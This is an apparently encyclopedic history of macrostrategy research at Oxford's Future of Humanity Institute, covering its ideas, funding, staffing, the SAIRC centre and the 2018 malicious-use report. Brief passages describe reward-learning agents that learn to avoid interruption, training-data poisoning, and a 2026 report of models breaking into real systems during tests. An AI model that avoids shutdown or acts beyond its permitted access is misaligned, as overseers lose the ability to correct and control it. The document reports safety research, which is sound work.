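# Macrostrategy research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2014–2024

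## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and what did it mean by macrostrategy?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-run prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 as a three-year project and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but its members also came from computer science, mathematics and economics. In its closing statement, FHI said it had tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. On its first website, in October 2005, FHI said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects".

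Much of the early work concerned human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic selection and other technology to improve human capacities. That work was winding down by 2010. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at the institute, writes in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that enhancement looked likely to matter little over the coming years compared with global catastrophes and artificial intelligence. In 2009 Bostrom had started a book on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Its chapter on AI dealt with superintelligence, meaning general machine intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability in virtually every domain. The chapter outgrew his plans because the problem turned out to be deeper and wider than he had expected. An early manuscript circulated at FHI's first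 conference explicitly about AI, in January 2011. The chapter was published in 2014 as a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which became a bestseller.

The research began before it was called macrostrategy, a word Sandberg dates to the institute's later years. One early public use was in April 2016, when Bostrom led a seminar at the Bank of England that the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) reported as a talk on macrostrategy. The abstract of Bostrom's *Macrostrategy* (2016) describes the problem as maximizing the expected value of the long-term consequences of present actions, for someone who cares about other people and gives no preference to those who live sooner. Such a person has to consider existential risk, future technology, and how far ahead it is possible to predict.

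Two definitions of macrostrategy circulated inside the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom defined it as the study of how "long-term outcomes for humanity may be connected to ...". Sandberg defined it as an investigation into "which crucial considerations are shaping what is at stake" for humanity's future. Sandberg's definition leaves out Bostrom's causal link to present actions and focuses on finding facts and arguments that change the stakes. The web page of the institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* uses Sandberg's definition almost word for word.

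Both definitions assume that people can study the far future with some rigour and that the results can inform decisions. Neither assumption is obviously true, and according to Sandberg the institute spent much of its life examining them. The name "macrostrategy" did not come into general use. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, uses it in its guide *Macrostrategy research* but regrets that the field has no agreed name.

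### Crucial considerations

Sandberg's definition relies on the idea of a crucial consideration. Bostrom (2014) illustrated it in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a lecture at All Souls College in Oxford, with the example of a hiker who carries a map, a compass and a supply of water. The hiker fine-tunes the heading and works out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, then notices that the compass needle has come loose from its magnet. All the careful reasoning about the heading is now useless because the compass reading had no relation to north.

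A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that, if taken into account, would radically change which course of action looks best. For a utilitarian, who wants to maximize total welfare, Bostrom defined it more precisely as one that would radically change the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal, such as promoting a certain technology. When several crucial considerations bear on the same subgoal and point in opposite directions, they form what he called a deliberation ladder. His main example asks whether to support more funding for nanotechnology, and it draws heavily on *Engines of Creation*, an earlier book by the engineer Eric Drexler, who later joined FHI.

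1. Nanotechnology could bring great benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. Fund it.
2. It could also yield new weapons of mass destruction that pose an existential risk. Do not fund it.
3. If the technology is possible, somebody will develop it sooner or later. Should responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first. Fund it.
4. The responsible people are already ahead. More money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare for its dangers. Do not add funding.
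5. Hardly anyone is preparing, and serious preparation will begin only once a massive project is under way. A project that starts early starts from a lower technological base and takes longer, which leaves more time for preparation. Push ahead as hard as possible.
6. Superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance might arrive first and remove much of the danger from nanotechnology. Both carry grave risks, but humanity will have to face those anyway, and nanotechnology would not reduce them. It is better for nanotechnology to come second. Oppose the funding.
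7. Opposition would antagonize scientists whose goodwill is worth more than any small effect on national budgets. Do not oppose it.

The advice changes at every step, though no step refutes the one before. The weapons in step 2 are just as dangerous in step 3, but they no longer decide the question. Some of the later steps depend on facts that can be investigated, such as who leads the field and when preparation usually begins. Step 6 depends on the order in which technologies not yet invented will arrive, which is much harder to know. Bostrom saw no reason to think that the sequence ends at step 7. His similar exercise on whether to vote in a national election had ten steps.

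Bostrom offered several reasons why this happens so often to a utilitarian and so seldom to someone who wants a healthy family and a decent career. He argued that billions of people have tried to live good ordinary lives and have had plenty of feedback, whereas most of what a utilitarian cares about lies in a distant future that nobody has experienced. The utilitarian's goal is also hard to state, for instance if the universe is infinite and already contains infinite amounts of good and bad. He added two reasons that were more speculative: humanity may be fairly close to a pivot point in its history, and researchers may only recently have acquired the conceptual tools for finding such arguments.

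### A rule of thumb and the picture behind it

Bostrom took his way of coping with endless ladders from chess. Players can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and score the position with a rough formula based on pieces, their mobility, king safety and control of the centre. For utilitarians, Bostrom offered a similar rule he named maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In his slides he wrote it as argmax [−P(existential catastrophe | action)], which means choosing the action that makes existential catastrophe least likely. Maxipok was only a rule of thumb, because someone who feared a future much worse than extinction might rightly accept slightly more existential risk to avoid it.

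The rule makes sense given a particular picture of history, in which present-day civilization sits in an unstable band of capability. Civilization can stay in the band for a while, but the longer the period, the more likely it is to leave, either down to extinction or up to technological maturity, a state in which capabilities are close to the feasible maximum. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture supports the upward path. Step 6 of the ladder also relies on it, which is why the ladder treats the risks of superintelligence as ones that humanity must face anyway. A mature civilization could spread through space and draw on its cosmic endowment, the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could in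 principle reach and use. The endowment is finite because the accelerating expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

Such a civilization might be controlled by a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses this term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A world government would not qualify if it faced independent space colonies. A singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but if it goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad, with no rival state to overtake it and nowhere to emigrate. Bostrom thought it more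 likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one.

Maxipok is still too abstract to guide everyday decisions, and in the 2014 lecture Bostrom tried to break it down into signposts, things the world should want more or less of. He wanted more international cooperation and faster progress on controlling AI and on biological cognitive enhancement, but slower progress in AI itself, computer hardware and nanotechnology. He could not tell whether more or less economic growth would be better. Even the effects of small actions were uncertain. On this view, a secretary in a computer science department who sets up a convenient mailing list might make the world slightly worse, if the main effect is to speed up AI.

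Bostrom admitted that he had no crisp answer to this problem. He suggested avoiding hasty and irrevocable acts, and building up civilization's capacity to deliberate wisely. He also advised changing one's mind by less than a new argument seems to justify, since another may soon follow. Someone who is part egoist and part altruist might even lean towards the egoist part until the altruistic reasoning becomes more stable. He also suggested investing in the search for more crucial considerations, which was the case for his own institute. That case is persuasive only if more analysis tends to make conclusions more stable, and the lecture offered no evidence that it does. A more modest defence is that acting on the first conclusion, without examining it, is no safer than acting on one reached after several more steps of reasoning.

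### Methods

Sandberg describes a habit of using approximate numbers to settle qualitative disputes about questions like these. If one factor is larger than another by many orders of magnitude, even a large error in the estimate won't change the conclusion. Bostrom's argument about "astronomical waste", which weighs delay in settling space against the risk of never settling it, has this form.

The size of the cosmic endowment shows how such a number is calculated. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives it as at least 10^85 computational operations, or 10^58 human lives if computers ran emulations of human brains. The first figure is based on estimates of how many stars a civilization could reach, how much of each star's output a shell of solar collectors could capture, how much computing that energy would support, and how long a star shines. The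 second follows if one emulated life takes about 10^27 operations. Even if the result is too high by a factor of 10^20, that leaves 10^38 lives, vastly more than the number of people who have ever lived.

This protects against errors in the arithmetic, but not against doubts about whether emulated people would matter morally or whether the value of lives adds up in this way. Very large stakes also create a problem known as "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of an enormous gain can outweigh every ordinary reason for action. Bostrom discussed it in a 2009 paper, and Sandberg acknowledges that it bears on whether studying exotic risks is rational at all. Very small probabilities are also hard to handle. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that when a calculation puts the probability of a disaster at, say, one in a billion, the chance that the calculation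 contains a mistake may be far greater. If one such calculation in a thousand is seriously wrong, that chance is a million times larger than the calculated risk. They applied the point to fears that particle accelerators might destroy the planet, and found flaws in earlier safety analyses.

The estimate of the endowment also relies on exploratory engineering, a method that Drexler pioneered. The engineer uses established physics and standard engineering principles to work out what a machine could do if built, even though nobody can build it yet and perhaps nobody ever will. The result is a lower bound on what future technology could achieve, not a forecast. We can't infer from a sound design for a shell of solar collectors whether anyone will want one, or when.

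The third method corrects for observation selection effects, which arise when the existence of an observer biases what the observer can find. Humans could not have evolved on a planet that a catastrophe had recently sterilized, so the absence of such catastrophes from Earth's recent past is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Bostrom, Milan Ćirković and Sandberg called this bias the "anthropic shadow". Other data can sometimes correct for it. Max Tegmark and Bostrom used planet formation rates to estimate how often natural events might destroy whole planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, since few later ones would have lasted long enough to produce observers. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that the disasters are rare. Several of FHI's results on extinction and alien life depend on this style of reasoning, which philosophers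 still dispute, as Sandberg concedes.

### Where macrostrategy stood in the institute

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016) named four core areas: macrostrategy, technical AI safety, AI strategy and biotechnology safety. The institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) described each in one line. AI safety meant computer science techniques for building safer systems. AI strategy covered how geopolitics, governance and strategic trends affect the development of advanced AI. Biorisk, the new name for biotechnology safety, covered especially dangerous pathogens. For macrostrategy, the update used Sandberg's formula about crucial considerations.

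The division was much less clean in practice. The macrostrategy section of the 2016 review included existential risk policy for the Finnish government, advice to Britain's aid ministry on setting priorities, a workshop on blockchain, and a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilizations. The review listed two papers by Bostrom on openness and policy in AI development under AI strategy instead, though they were as strategic as anything the institute produced.

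Researchers also worked across team lines. The updates for the first two quarters of 2017 listed some researchers under a joint heading, "Macrostrategy and AI Strategy". In the first quarter, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) listed Andrew Snyder-Beattie there while he was writing papers on biosecurity, and listed Drexler under AI safety while he was finishing the Fermi paradox paper with Ord and Sandberg, who both belonged to the joint group. The team labels therefore do not reliably show who was doing macrostrategy. From here on, the word means cross-cutting strategic work by FHI staff on any team, excluding technical research on AI safety and work on particular pathogens.

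## Who did the research, and who paid for it?

The Future of Humanity Institute began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Money was short, and Sandberg recalls that staff sometimes had to research less relevant topics to pay the bills. They also had to write papers that other academics would recognize as scholarship. They produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007 and had 32 more in preparation.

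The date of Sandberg's arrival at the institute is slightly uncertain. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* gives January 2006, while the University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's *Anders Sandberg* places him at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics until 2007. The institute and the centre shared offices and an EU-funded project on human enhancement, so their staffs were not clearly separate.

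The core of long-serving researchers formed gradually. Bostrom and Sandberg were there almost from the start, and the philosopher Toby Ord was writing with Bostrom by 2006. Drexler joined in 2011, and FHI hired Stuart Armstrong the same year to work on technical AI safety. Owen Cotton-Barratt became important later, first for his work on risk and policy and then as head of the institute's training programme. FHI also had research associates, who collaborated with the staff but mostly had jobs elsewhere. One was the economist Robin Hanson, whose personal blog, *Overcoming Bias*, began as a group blog that FHI helped to start in 2006. Another was the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom and wrote several papers with Sandberg.

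Staffing is better documented for 2016 and 2017 than for the years before and after. The sources are the 2016 annual review and three updates for 2017, the first issued in spring (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017) and the third in autumn (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017).

| Period | Size | Known arrivals | Known departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2008 | Bostrom and three salaried researchers at first | Sandberg, Rebecca Roache, Rafaela Hillerbrand, Nicholas Shackel | Hillerbrand |
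| 2010–2012 | No figure | Eric Mandelbaum, Drexler, Armstrong, Daniel Dewey, Vincent Müller | Mandelbaum |
| 2016 | About 24, up by a third | Piers Millett, Miles Brundage, Jan Leike, Carrick Flynn, Kathryn Mecrow, William MacAskill, Hilary Greaves | Feng Zhou, Cecilia Tilli, Ben Levinstein; Leike moved to DeepMind but stayed on as an associate |
| 2017 | 17 people in the autumn list of researchers | Allan Dafoe, Tanya Singh, Laura Pomarius, Jade Leung | Mecrow, Sebastian Farquhar, Kyle Scott, Niel Bowerman |
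| 2018–early 2020 | Around 40 at the peak | First research scholars and scholarship students | No list |

These figures count different groups of people. The 24 in 2016 included research associates and support staff. The 17 in 2017 included an intern, a visiting student and a doctoral student, but left out most of the operations staff. Sandberg's figure of 40 covers only staff, not the additional interns, summer fellows and academic visitors. The institute clearly grew fast after 2016, but these figures are too inconsistent to calculate a reliable growth rate.

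Some of the people who ran the office also did research. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an early administrator, became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Flynn arrived with a Yale law degree and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. By the end of 2016 he was research project manager and had written a paper with Bostrom and Dafoe on policy for superintelligence. Bowerman dealt with prospective donors and gave evidence to a European Parliament committee on the ethics of AI. Sandberg thinks the overlap helped, because most of the really successful operations people took part in the discussions and the writing.

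### From the Martin School to Open Philanthropy

Sandberg attributes 60% of the institute's funding for 2005–2016 to the Oxford Martin School, 20% to the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% to private donors. The Martin School is an interdisciplinary body within the university, named after its benefactor James Martin. It gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, the second sum for work on the effects of future technology. Amlin paid £0.9 million from 2013 to 2016, and individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. These sums total about £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year. Sandberg's breakdown seems incomplete, since it omits the EU enhancement project and two large awards that FHI won in 2015.

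The early funding was tied to particular subjects. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a systemic risk by relying on the same few imperfect catastrophe models, since an error in a shared model could hurt all of them at once. The collaboration produced a scoring system for such risks in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit, and FHI later handed it to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

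Funding rose sharply after the success of *Superintelligence*. In 2015 FHI researchers received $1.8 million in the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $1.5 million for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC), FHI's joint project with Cambridge.

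The other award that year was a €2 million Advanced Grant from the European Research Council. According to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), Bostrom wanted to find something better than the precautionary principle, which calls for caution until scientists have resolved the uncertainty about a possible danger. He pointed out that investigating the danger may itself be dangerous, as with experiments in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Many decisions also depend more on moral questions, such as what people owe to future generations, than on unresolved scientific ones.

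This grant paid for work much closer to the institute's main interests. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, a project report in the European Commission's research database, covers the year to March 2021. It credits the project with Bostrom's papers on policy for superintelligence and on the "vulnerable world", a long report by Drexler on how advanced AI might develop, and contributions to Ord's book *The Precipice*. During the project, information hazards (the risks of spreading true information) replaced geoengineering as one of the case studies.

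Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker closely tied to the foundation Good Ventures, then became the most important funder. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) describes the first major grant, of £1,620,452. FHI planned to put £1 million of it into unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on junior staff. Its income and spending were then each about £1 million a year, and most of the income came from academic grants that arrived in unpredictable lumps. With a year's spending in reserve, it could hire without waiting for a grant decision, or keep a researcher on between grants. In the spring of 2017, FHI expected to spend £1.3 million that year and thought that, with three new hires, its funds and pledges would last until early 2020.

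Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, gave several reasons for it. He considered Bostrom an unusually original thinker and *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk up to then, and he hoped the money would increase Bostrom's output. He also valued the breadth of the other researchers and their collaboration with Google DeepMind. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable focus and record on strategic questions about AI risk.

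It also had specific reservations. It thought junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior figure and might have chosen better projects, or carried them out better, with more guidance. A large share of the most influential work came from Bostrom, who was already funded and gave junior staff fairly little guidance, so extra money might buy much less than a proportional increase in results. FHI also had little experience of policy advocacy and limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology. The assessment was frank, but it had close links to FHI. Beckstead had co-written an FHI report with Bostrom and Ord in 2014, and FHI staff reviewed the page before publication.

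The second major grant, from Open Philanthropy, was far larger. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced up to £13.3 million, the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history, with £6 million committed up front. Beckstead said he hoped it would expand the institute's work and let talented new people enter the field. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the largest parts were for a training programme under Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity and AI governance. After revisions up to January 2021, the ceiling was £13,428,434 over three years. Open Philanthropy had by then committed $12,250,810 (very roughly £9–10 million), and the rest depended on successful hiring.

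That condition mattered because FHI found hiring the hardest thing to do inside the university. Sandberg says a large part of the grant remained unspent because the faculty had limited capacity to process appointments and later imposed hiring freezes. He gives no figure. He also describes the Open Philanthropy money as unrestricted, which fits the 2017 grant better than the 2018 one.

Open Philanthropy then recommended smaller awards: £1,298,023 for more research scholars in May 2020, $939,263 for new doctoral positions, and $3,121,861 for scholars programmes in 2021. Including two minor grants for operations and a survey, it committed about $20 million from 2017 onwards, several times what the three early sources had given in a decade. FHI no longer had to scramble for academic grants, but it now relied heavily on one sympathetic funder.

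### Contracts, whiteboards and subgroups

New researchers usually got contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that dismissing anyone at the university was practically impossible, so short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates. He estimates that about 30% of hires were offered an extension. He also thinks the system selected for people who loved the work over people mainly interested in a career. It may also have put off good candidates who needed a secure job, but he offers no evidence on that.

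Planning meetings were rare, and most meetings were for discussing ideas or presenting research, often informally at the big whiteboards in Littlegate House, FHI's offices in central Oxford. At the institute's peak, staff squeezed desks into every space, research meetings were standing room only, and Sandberg often failed to reach his office in the morning because he got into a conversation on the way. The institute gave little weight to credentials or to staying within one's discipline.

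Researchers were largely free to choose what they studied. In autumn 2017, the institute reported that Sandberg was preparing papers on subjects including information hazards, near misses in nuclear war, the smallest viable human population and vacuum decay. As funding grew, staff could also set up subgroups with wide autonomy. One worked on biosafety and another on population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

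The Global Priorities Project was a joint venture between the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It studied how governments should set priorities and handle unprecedented technological risks. For the Finnish government, its researchers reviewed more than a hundred possible measures against existential risk and selected three: cooperative planning for extreme pandemics, better governance of geoengineering, and institutions to represent future generations. In Britain, Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2016. According to FHI's annual review, the committee referred to his evidence and the project's written submission when it recommended a standing commission on AI. The project contributed to that recommendation, though nobody can tell whether the committee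 would have made it anyway. In January 2017 the government announced that it would create the commission. By spring 2017 the project's policy work had moved into FHI.

In 2016 FHI also recruited the philosophers MacAskill and Greaves to set up a separate Oxford institute where economists and philosophers could study effective altruism formally. The donor Luke Ding offered to pay MacAskill's salary for five years, and Greaves's for four if no other money turned up. The institute became the Global Priorities Institute, which is distinct from the similarly named Global Priorities Project.

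### Training newcomers

FHI had plenty of applicants, but Sandberg complained that too many had narrow interests and little wish to connect their work with anyone else's. The Research Scholars Programme, which Cotton-Barratt led from 2018, aimed to train people with a broader outlook. It paid early-career researchers a salary for two years, and one FHI advertisement offered senior scholars between £32,236 and £36,609 a year.

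According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, scholars spent most of their time on their own projects. These did not have to be macrostrategy, or even research, as long as scholars chose them with long-term consequences in mind. Scholars could take on a supervised six-week project four times a year, and in the second year each chose a larger one lasting three to six months. Each scholar met a personal adviser every fortnight and chose an advisory board, which took part in quarterly reviews. The institute discouraged people from applying if they wanted detailed management or already knew what they wanted to work on.

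Scholars contributed to papers on AI safety, biosecurity and human extinction, and to a widely cited *Science* study of government measures against COVID-19. Ten left in the autumn of 2020, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight. Three took up or continued jobs at FHI: Cassidy Nelson in biotechnology, Chris van Merwijk in AI safety and Max Daniel as manager of the scholars programme. Ozzie Gooen had a $200,000 grant to run his own research institute. The other four went on to research posts or further degrees. The programme supplied FHI with staff. It is harder to say how much it changed the scholars' careers, because people selected for curiosity and initiative might have done well anyway.

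The doctoral scholarships, also new in 2018, supported students already working towards an Oxford DPhil (the university's PhD) on subjects close to FHI's. The 2018 donation covered up to eight students. Scholars came from law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, which brought in expertise that a philosophy faculty found hard to hire. FHI also ran a shorter summer fellowship. In 2020 it took place remotely over six weeks, and *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* records 27 places and about 300 applications.

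### The limits of informality

The loose arrangement suited a small group working on questions that had no established discipline. Bostrom could spend several years on *Superintelligence*, and Drexler and Ord could study alien civilizations without having to justify it to a department. Sandberg advises anyone starting a similar institute that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum.

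He is less satisfied with how the institute handled its growth in staff. Beyond a certain size, he writes, an informal structure has to give way to a more formal one. Managing that without either bureaucracy or a failure to delegate is tricky, and "in my opinion we somewhat failed". Open Philanthropy had already pointed to the lack of guidance for junior staff in March 2017, and within months the Future of Humanity Institute was planning to make its research management "more modular" and taking on 50% more office space. The scholars programme, with its advisers and quarterly reviews, gave some newcomers the attention that earlier junior researchers had lacked.

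Open Philanthropy's other worry, that too much depended on Bostrom, was only partly right. Under Dafoe, the AI governance team became the institute's largest, so extra money could produce more work where a second senior researcher was available to lead it. More such people were hard to find, and Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments from disciplines outside philosophy. The faculty froze all hiring in 2020, so it is unclear whether a better-organized FHI could have kept growing.

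## What came of the joint AI strategy centre with Cambridge?

In July 2015, FHI and its Cambridge counterpart, CSER, won funding for SAIRC, their joint centre on AI policy. Bostrom directed it, and FHI housed it in Oxford.

### The grant and the proposal

The money came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In January 2015 FLI had published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. Many leading AI researchers signed it, and Elon Musk responded by committing $10 million. Open Philanthropy also contributed. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, nearly 300 applicants competed, and 37 teams were to share about $7 million for up to three years. SAIRC was the only research centre on the list, and its recommended $1.5 million was more than a fifth of the total. The other 36 teams averaged about $150,000 each.

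According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the award was about £1 million and would let FHI become the largest institute in the world working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. The field was very small, and over three years the award came to about £330,000 a year, shared between two universities.

The Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* contains the applicants' summary. They promised to develop policies that governments and industry leaders could enact to make AI safer and more beneficial in the longer term. They saw danger both from "bad actors", such as irresponsible governments, and from the unprecedented power of the technology itself. They argued that policy had often come after powerful technologies such as nuclear fission, and that catastrophic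 risks had followed. They thought safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put into practice, and so needed to be developed before superintelligence became feasible. The centre would formulate, analyse and test these strategies.

The case for an early start is reasonable if the lead times are that long. The promise to test policies is harder to keep, since nobody can try out a policy on a technology that doesn't exist, and the summary gives no method. It also doesn't explain how irresponsible governments would come to adopt rules meant to restrain them. In the same round, FLI funded a smaller project by Owen Cotton-Barratt that complicated the case for starting early. He pointed out that work on distant problems can wait and may attract more people later, whereas work on near-term problems has to happen now or not at all. He planned to model that trade-off and work out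 which AI safety projects to fund first.

FLI expected most of its projects to start by September 2015, and Kumar says SAIRC was founded that year, but Sandberg says 2016. The first known appointments date from 2016, so the most likely explanation is that the centre existed formally for some months before it had staff.

### Staff, workshops and papers

femtech.health's *Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre AI Hubs*, a directory entry that seems to copy FHI's own wording, divides the centre's work into a technical line and a strategic line. The technical researchers were to solve the problem of building AI systems that remain safe even when they are highly capable. The strategic line presumably covered the policy questions in the proposal.

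The Future of Humanity Institute announced two appointments, one suited to technical work and one to policy. Jan Leike worked on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He was the only researcher known to have joined for the technical work, and he moved to DeepMind later that year. Miles Brundage became the centre's policy research fellow. He began a game-theoretic model of openness in AI research and started turning it into a computer simulation.

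The centre also held workshops. In May 2016 ten people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group working on AI safety, flew to Oxford for a week on the control problem, or how to keep advanced AI under human control. They also discussed strategy, including whether countries might build general AI together as they had built the International Space Station. A four-day workshop with CSER, Policies for Responsible AI Development, was closer to the proposal. According to Kumar, the participants did group exercises on classifying risks, international governance and surveillance. Kumar does not list any policies that came out of the workshop.

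Kumar credits three papers to the grant. The first two were Bostrom's on openness in AI development and a draft by Toby Ord on the lessons of the atomic bomb, which compared the bomb's politics, secrecy and technical development with those of AI. The third, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, dealt with systems that learn from rewards. If an overseer keeps stopping such a system partway through a task, it may learn to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong described a way to prevent certain learning systems from learning anything from the interruptions. More than a hundred media articles mentioned the paper.

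It is difficult to say how much of this SAIRC made possible. Armstrong, for instance, held a fellowship from a separate programme at FHI, the Alexander Tamas Initiative. FHI used several sources of money to support one small group, so more than one funder could reasonably count the same paper among its results.

### The report on malicious use

The centre's best-known product began as "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a workshop held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute described it beforehand as a SAIRC event. Brundage chaired it with Shahar Avin of CSER. Specialists in cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons, counterterrorism and AI safety spent the first day discussing possible attacks, then defences. A smaller group stayed for the second day, voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable, and agreed that the subject needed a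 research agenda.

A year later the agenda had grown into a long report with 26 authors, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). Seven authors gave FHI as their affiliation, four CSER and three OpenAI. The rest included people from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the security company Endgame. Although the centre was founded to prepare for superintelligence, this report, its main publication, considered only deliberate attacks using technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It set aside accidents, unemployment and races between developers who cut back on safety.

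Much of the argument in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* concerns the cost of labour. A criminal can send one crude fraudulent email to millions of people and profit from the few who fall for it, or study one victim and write a convincing message that seems to come from a colleague, which is called spear phishing. Spear phishing works better but takes hours of skilled effort. If AI does the research and writing, the attacker no longer has to choose between scale and quality, and doesn't need to speak the victim's language. The paper predicted the same for other attacks that need skilled people. More groups could carry them out, existing attackers could strike more often, and people who had never been worth the effort of attacking could become targets.

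They applied this reasoning to three domains.

- **Digital security.** They expected cheaper hacking, faster discovery of software flaws, and attacks on AI systems themselves, for example by slipping misleading examples into the training data.
- **Physical security.** Cheap drones had already given groups such as Islamic State a way to attack from the air. Autonomy would let one person direct many drones at once, and open-source software for recognizing faces and coordinating swarms was easy to find. Defences such as radar, lasers and nets were expensive, so places other than airports and military bases would stay exposed for some time.
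- **Political security.** Many authoritarian governments could collect data on most of their citizens but could not afford to analyse it all. AI would reduce that cost. Fake video would deceive people, and it would also make it easier for the guilty to dismiss genuine footage as fake.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) acknowledged that the evidence was thin and that no publicly documented attack was known to have used AI. Its best example was an experiment by the security company ZeroFox, whose researchers built a system that wrote tweets to match each target's interests. A high proportion of the targets clicked on a link that could have been malicious. In a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, 62% of respondents thought attackers would be using AI within a year.

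The four main recommendations were general. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously and let it influence what they study. The field should borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, above all "red teaming", in which an organization has experts attack its own systems to find weak points. More kinds of people should be included in the discussion. The more specific ideas, such as assessing risks before publishing a result, were presented as questions for further research. The authors said they preferred to draw attention to possible measures than to propose detailed ones that might not be viable. That was sensible given how much they disagreed, but the recommendations were far from being policies that governments could enact.

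### The forecasts in 2026

The five-year horizon ended in about 2023, so a forecast that holds in 2026 may have come true later than predicted.

The forecast about software flaws holds up well. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) put the year's total at over 100,000 by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of known flaws, but if that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubles too.

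Brundage and colleagues also expected defence to be uneven. Large organizations would protect themselves, while small firms, poorer states and individuals would depend on the protection built into the products they used. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, according to Krebs on Security (October 2026) in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Progress elsewhere has been slower, and finding flaws easily does little for defence until someone writes and installs the fixes. Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported VulnCheck's count of the flaws in the AI company Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers.

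The 2018 report suggested sharing some AI hacking tools only with trusted organizations, which could use them to find and fix flaws. Anthropic did something very similar in April 2026, when it limited a new model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the report's 26 authors, though that doesn't show that the report influenced the decision.

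Brundage and colleagues doubted that restrictions could contain such capabilities. In one of their fictional scenarios, criminal gangs adopt a new way of finding flaws a year or two after big companies do. The real delay may be shorter. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (October 2026) estimated that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A restricted release may therefore give defenders only about half a year's head start.

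The decision to leave out accidents now looks like a more serious limitation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told the tests were simulations, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Nobody meant to attack those systems, so the cases fall outside the 2018 definition of malicious use.

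### The Leverhulme Centre

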